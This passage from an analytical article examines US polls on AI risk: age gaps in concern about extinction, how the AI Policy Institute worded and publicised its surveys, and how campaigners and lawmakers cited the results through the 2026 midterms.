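Monmouth and YouGov found opposite age patterns in fear of AI. In Monmouth's telephone poll, 46% of adults under 35 and 61% of those 55 and older were worried about a threat to the human race. In YouGov's April follow-up, 60% of adults under 30 and 30% of those 65 and older were concerned. Monmouth's gap was barely larger than its margin of error, but YouGov's was twice as wide, and YouGov's earlier poll of 20,810 people had also found older adults less concerned. Elsey and Moss also found older respondents less likely to expect extinction.

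One possible explanation is that some of YouGov's young respondents did not answer sincerely. The Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* warns that such respondents tend to answer "yes" and that opt-in polls can be wrong about rare views, such as belief in conspiracy theories. YouGov's results fit this explanation well, because the age gap for alien invasion was about as big as the gap for AI, and it seems unlikely that young Americans are so much more afraid of aliens than older Americans are.

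But it would take a lot of insincere people to produce the whole gap. Suppose that sincere young adults were no more concerned than people over 65 (30%), and that insincere ones always said "concerned". If *s* is the insincere share of the under-30s, then

0.30 × (1 − s) + s = 0.60, so s ≈ 0.43

Since about a fifth of American adults are under 30, these insincere young respondents would make up nearly 9% of YouGov's sample. They would also have said they were concerned about every threat on the list. Only 10% of all respondents did that, so almost everyone in that 10% would have to be young and insincere. People who clicked at random would have even less effect. They would choose "concerned" only about half the time, so they could not raise the figure to 60%, however many of them there were.

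Insincere answers from young people also can't explain why older people's answers differed so much. Monmouth and YouGov were 14 points apart on the young but 31 on the old, although their age brackets don't match exactly. Older people who join an online panel may be more at ease with technology than others their age, and Elsey and Moss found that people who rarely used the internet tended to be more concerned about AI. But YouGov found less concern about extinction among people who never used AI tools (37%) than among those who used them somewhat or very often (63%).

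The wording of the questions probably explains more of the age gap. In YouGov's follow-up, 62% of adults under 30 were concerned about the end of the human race *from any cause*, compared with 29% of those 65 and older. This is almost the same gap as for AI, so the gap seems to have had little to do with AI. When YouGov asked about AI without mentioning extinction, older people were more negative. In June, 40% of those 65 and older thought AI's overall effect on society was negative, compared with 27% of adults under 30. The older group was also more likely to support a pause (61% to 47%), as it was in Elsey and Moss's poll. Insincere "yes" answers would have raised young adults' support for a pause too.

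Monmouth asked only whether AI "could eventually pose a threat" to the human race, after several questions on AI in schools, weapons and power plants. Older people may have answered mainly from their dislike of AI, while YouGov's list of catastrophes drew out a fear of extinction that is more common among the young. A split-sample test of both questions could check this.

By 2026 the age gap in YouGov's extinction question had disappeared, with 43% of adults under 30 and 44% of those 65 and older concerned. But young adults had become more pessimistic than older ones about AI's wider effects. In June and July 2026, a random-sample poll by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 47% of adults under 30, and 30% of those 65 and older, expected AI to have a negative impact on the country over the next ten years. That 17-point gap exceeds its margin of error of about 11 points. In YouGov's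 polls, concern about extinction among adults under 30 fell from 60% in April 2023 to 43% in 2026, while the share who considered AI's effects on society negative rose from 27% in June 2023 to 44%, on slightly different wording. Young people's views on the two questions may really have diverged, or YouGov's panel may have had fewer insincere young respondents in 2026 than in 2023.

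## The AI Policy Institute's polls and how campaigners and lawmakers used the numbers

YouGov also ran the first polls for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), but AIPI chose the questions and announced the results. Daniel Colson, who had earlier co-founded a financial technology company backed by Sam Altman, launched the institute in August 2023 with a press release about a poll of voters. In that release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, AIPI wrote that the field lacked an organisation "to both gauge and shape public opinion", and that it wanted to "pressure lawmakers to take action". Its core mission was to show that the public had valid concerns about AI.

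AIPI's mission gives it a reason to ask questions that bring out concern and to report the most striking answers. But YouGov conducted the interviews and AIPI published the toplines, so outsiders could compare AIPI's claims with the results.

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) named no funders in its launch release. In a 2026 appeal for donations, it reported receiving about $2.3 million over twelve months, including grants of $1.435 million and $200,000 from the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund. AIPI planned to spend about a quarter of its $3.87 million budget for 2026 on polling, research and events.

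### The July poll and its press release

YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters online from 18 to 21 July. AIPI reported that 76% of them "believe" AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. AI Impacts lists the answers as 24% extremely concerned, 19% very concerned and 33% somewhat concerned (76% in total), with 18% not at all concerned, so the question seems to have been about concern rather than belief.

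There is some basis for counting all these people as believers, since anyone concerned about a threat presumably thinks it possible. But "76% believe" suggests firm conviction, and only 43% were very or extremely concerned. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* repeated AIPI's claim almost word for word, so its readers did not learn that the largest group was only "somewhat" concerned.

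The answer options probably raised the figure too. YouGov's April poll, which found 46% concerned that AI would end the human race, offered two levels of concern and two of unconcern. AIPI's July question offered three levels of concern and only one of unconcern, according to AI Impacts. A slightly uneasy person who would have picked "not very concerned" in April had to choose between "somewhat" and "not at all" in July.

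AIPI also reported that 86% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event, although its headline put the figure at 83%. The 86% is the sum of those who called this extremely likely (28%), very likely (25%) and somewhat likely (33%). A "catastrophic event" could be a stock-market crash or the end of humanity, so this result is weak evidence of voters' views on extinction.

The claim that 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up is harder to check. AI Impacts lists no question with that pair of results. It does list one with 72% to 12% and another with 82% to 8%, so AIPI may have joined halves of two questions, or AI Impacts may have copied a number wrongly. The same 72% and 8% appear in *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, an article on a survey by the Sentience Institute, a research group, but they could come from AIPI's release. Four points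 make little difference here anyway. The wording of the proposal mattered much more, as AI Impacts' figures for four questions in the July poll show:

| What voters judged | For slowing or pausing | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Going "slowly and deliberately", or speeding up | 82% | 8% |
| Slowing down development and deployment, or doing both more quickly | 72% | 12% |
| Whether stopping or significantly slowing AI progress would be good | 62% | 26% |
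| A legally enforced pause on advanced AI research | 49% | 25% |

Support was 33 points lower for the only proposal that involved a law than for the vaguest one. Most people would want anything dangerous handled "slowly and deliberately," and a developer who opposed every new rule could agree with that.

The first two questions also seem to have left out the option of continuing at the current pace. When Public First offered that option in March, 39% chose it, 33% wanted to slow down and 11% wanted to accelerate. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 49% thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 2.5% thought it too slow. Few people in any of these polls wanted faster progress, but a majority favored slowing down only when the pollster left out the status quo.

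AIPI did not always exaggerate its results. It put support for a federal AI agency at "more than" 3 to 1, although the result, 56% to 14%, was 4 to 1. In a second release about the July poll, it accurately described support for a legal pause as "about half". It also reported there that 65% wanted developers to show that advanced models were safe before releasing them, while 11% opposed this. A proposal combining licences, safety evaluations and independent audits was supported by 64% and opposed by 13%. AIPI asked about the three measures together, so a voter who wanted audits but not licences had no way to say so.

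### The September and December polls

From 2 to 6 September, YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI). AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports that 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23% supported it. To open-source a model usually means to publish its "weights", the numbers it has learned in training, so that others can run it or train it further. AIPI said it had simplified the question because most respondents would not know about weights. That was sensible, but if most did not know about weights, this suggests that few had an opinion on open-sourcing beforehand. They answered after reading brief arguments, and 30% still took neither side.

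In the same release, AIPI claimed that 71% of voters considered AI's potential risks greater than its benefits. The answer they chose also favoured erring on the side of caution, while the other 29% worried that too much caution would deprive people of the benefits. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases but wants companies to test it carefully would probably have joined the 71%. The two shares add up to 100%, so AIPI apparently gave people no way to say they were unsure.

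Another result went to the news site Vox as an exclusive. According to *A recent poll reveals that 63% of Americans believe AI regulation should actively prevent superintelligent AI*, a summary of the Vox story, 63% of respondents wanted regulation to prevent AI from becoming superintelligent, meaning far more capable than humans. Sigal Samuel, who wrote the story, linked such results to a wider loss of faith in technology companies, writing that Americans "increasingly distrust tech executives and the idea that tech progress is positive by default" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2023).

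The AI Policy Institute asked about the European Union's AI Act in a poll of 1,222 people on 13 December. It reported that, after a description of the act, 48% thought the EU should pass it and 13% thought it should not. Support for similar rules in the United States was 64%. The extra 16 points may come from the question on American rules, which included the phrase "prioritizing safety over speed", or from voters who had no view on what Europeans should do.

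### Did the arguments steer the answers?

These polls are open to the obvious objection that voters read arguments written by an advocacy group before answering many of the policy questions. Critics have since made similar complaints about other pollsters. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, accuses the firm Blue Rose Research of using leading questions and false choices to find out which messages about AI and jobs would help Democratic candidates. But the foundation also accepts that the public's anxieties about AI are real.

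One reply is that pollsters who gave no arguments got similar results. In April, well over half of YouGov's respondents backed a six-month pause without reading any arguments, while 49% of AIPI's respondents backed a legally enforced pause. Monmouth found almost the same support for a federal agency as AIPI did. In an August YouGov poll, 52% of citizens wanted much more AI regulation, 26% wanted somewhat more, and 3% wanted less.

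In two polls, most respondents supported government action on AI even after hearing arguments against it. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023) commissioned a poll of 1,006 adults in September 2023, and 62% wanted the government to have its own AI experts even after hearing an objection about "big government". In a 2025 survey by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, 59% to 69% found the arguments against regulating AI programs that make decisions about people convincing, while 77% to 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. 79% then supported compulsory government testing of such programs before use.

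This evidence makes it unlikely that AIPI's arguments created the support for regulation. It can't confirm the exact level of support for a specific proposal such as licensing, because the other pollsters asked about different proposals. The most inflated claims, the 76% and the 86%, came mainly from combining "somewhat" answers with stronger ones and from how AIPI described the total. Balanced arguments in the questions would not have fixed either problem.

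### How campaigners used the numbers

The Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, commissioned a poll before AIPI existed. Its pollster, Change Research, surveyed 1,208 registered voters online from 28 April to 2 May 2023. The group published the results on 4 May, the day the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI went to the White House to discuss AI. *By 2-to-1 margin, voters nationwide want Congress to regulate AI* (2023) presented the results as a call for Congress to act.

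On 16 May, when Altman testified in the Senate, the Tech Oversight Project promoted the same poll again. It listed identical findings under a new headline quoting his testimony, *My worst fear is that we cause significant harm to the world*. Reporters covering the hearing thus received a release that looked new but reported answers that were already two weeks old.

The 2-to-1 margin in the headline was 41% for Congress and 20% for technology companies as the "driving force" behind AI rules. The other 39% were not sure. The Tech Oversight Project's *Nationwide Survey* (2023) included a reason with each answer. The reason for choosing Congress was that it "represents the public interest", and the reason for choosing the companies was their "deep expertise". The answer for Congress also criticised the companies' profit motives, but the answer for the companies did not criticise Congress.

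The group drew a more misleading claim from a second question, which asked voters to choose between swift action by Congress to make AI private, fair and safe (54%) and the statement that regulation would stifle innovation and put the United States at a disadvantage (15%). It concluded that "only 15% of Americans" believed regulation would stifle innovation. But many people who expect regulation to slow innovation may want it anyway, and they could pick only one answer. When CISSM let people judge each argument separately, majorities found the arguments against regulation convincing, including one that too much caution would hurt innovation.

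Campaigners also used polls they had not paid for. In May, Reuters reported that 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and quoted Landon Klein, director of US policy at the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter. In Daily Maverick's version of the story, Klein called it "telling" that "such a broad swath of Americans worry about the negative effects of AI". His wording was more careful than the headline's, but it still served the institute's interests. Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety cited the same poll in its press release for the extinction statement.

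The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported that three-quarters of the 2,000 adults in the institute's own survey wanted strong regulation of AI development.

Some campaigners now use surveys to test messages. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises more when the harm affects people's daily lives, such as lost jobs or damage to mental health. It argues that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attacks such research as a search for "whatever messages will turn people against AI". Testing messages is normal in political campaigns, but it shows only which arguments work on people who have just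 read them, and the public as a whole may never hear those arguments.

### The voluntary commitments and the executive order

Ipsos, a commercial pollster rather than a campaign group, surveyed 1,000 adults online on 24 July, three days after seven companies made their voluntary commitments at the White House. Ipsos' *Most Americans want tech companies to commit to AI safeguards* (2023) reports that 77% supported the promise to test systems for security before release, and 71% agreed that Congress should turn the commitments into law. Only 48% trusted the companies to keep them, while 42% did not.

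Only 32% had heard of the commitments before the survey, so at least 39% of all respondents (71 minus 32) wanted to give legal force to promises that were new to them. They could still sincerely want binding rules, particularly if they distrusted the companies. The agree/disagree format may also have raised the 71% figure.

Ipsos' *There’s strong bipartisan support for Biden’s executive order on AI* reported that more than 70% of Democrats and of Republicans favoured developing standards to test that AI systems are safe, a measure in the order Biden issued in October. Republican voters may well have been less supportive of the order itself because it came from Biden.

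### Lawmakers and the polls

Lawmakers' own use of the polls is harder to trace. When Pew published its finding of growing concern about AI in August 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, was working with the Republican Josh Hawley on a bill to license AI products. Courthouse News' *Americans concerned about growth of AI tech as Congress eyes regulation* reported that Blumenthal's office did not immediately reply to a request for comment. In May he had given a reason other than public concern for acting, saying that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

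The Senate also held nine private "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, at which senators questioned executives, researchers and campaigners. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) describes the eighth, on "doomsday scenarios". Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, began by asking the 17 participants for their p(doom), or how likely they thought AI was to cause a catastrophe. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had signed the pause letter, said afterwards that those who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI.

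Miller's list of the issues discussed that day includes competition with China, bioweapons and possible regulators, but not public opinion. Participants may still have cited polls in the room or in their written statements. Schumer's question shows that he wanted to know how likely experts thought a disaster was, which polls of voters don't measure.

In its 2026 appeal for donations, AIPI wrote that more than 30 members of Congress had publicly discussed highly advanced AI or humans losing control of it, and claimed "substantial credit for a sizable portion of this shift". It said it had given its polling directly to senior policymakers in both parties. But it described testimony to Congress by its president, Mark Beall, as the turning point, and AI had also advanced a great deal by then. AIPI was also asking for money, so it had good reason to overstate its influence.

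### Polls for the 2026 midterm elections

In January 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) polled 2,830 likely voters in ten closely contested House districts. In February, it polled 3,969 in eight states, most of which had competitive Senate races. AIPI's *New Polling* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents in both polls wanted "regulatory guardrails", while 8% in the districts and 6% in the states preferred no regulation.

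The ten districts had an average of 283 respondents each, which gives a margin of error of nearly 6 points for a single district even by the formula for a simple random sample. That hardly matters when support is at 81%. The choice respondents were given is a bigger problem, because "guardrails" can mean anything from a label on AI-generated pictures to a licence for every large model, and few people want no rules at all. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a national poll of 1,007 likely voters in June, has the same problem. In that poll, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A candidate could promise guardrails and an off switch without taking a position on any bill then before Congress.

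Other polls asked more directly about votes. The consumer group Public Citizen lists an AIPI poll from January 2024 in which 76% of voters, including 71% of Republicans, preferred a candidate who supported regulating AI. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) reports that most Americans would be willing to vote against candidates over their position on the issue. The institute opposed plans to override state AI laws, but it tried to word its questions neutrally, and some respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry. Respondents to questions like these have to imagine an election about AI, but real candidates also differ on prices, health care and immigration.
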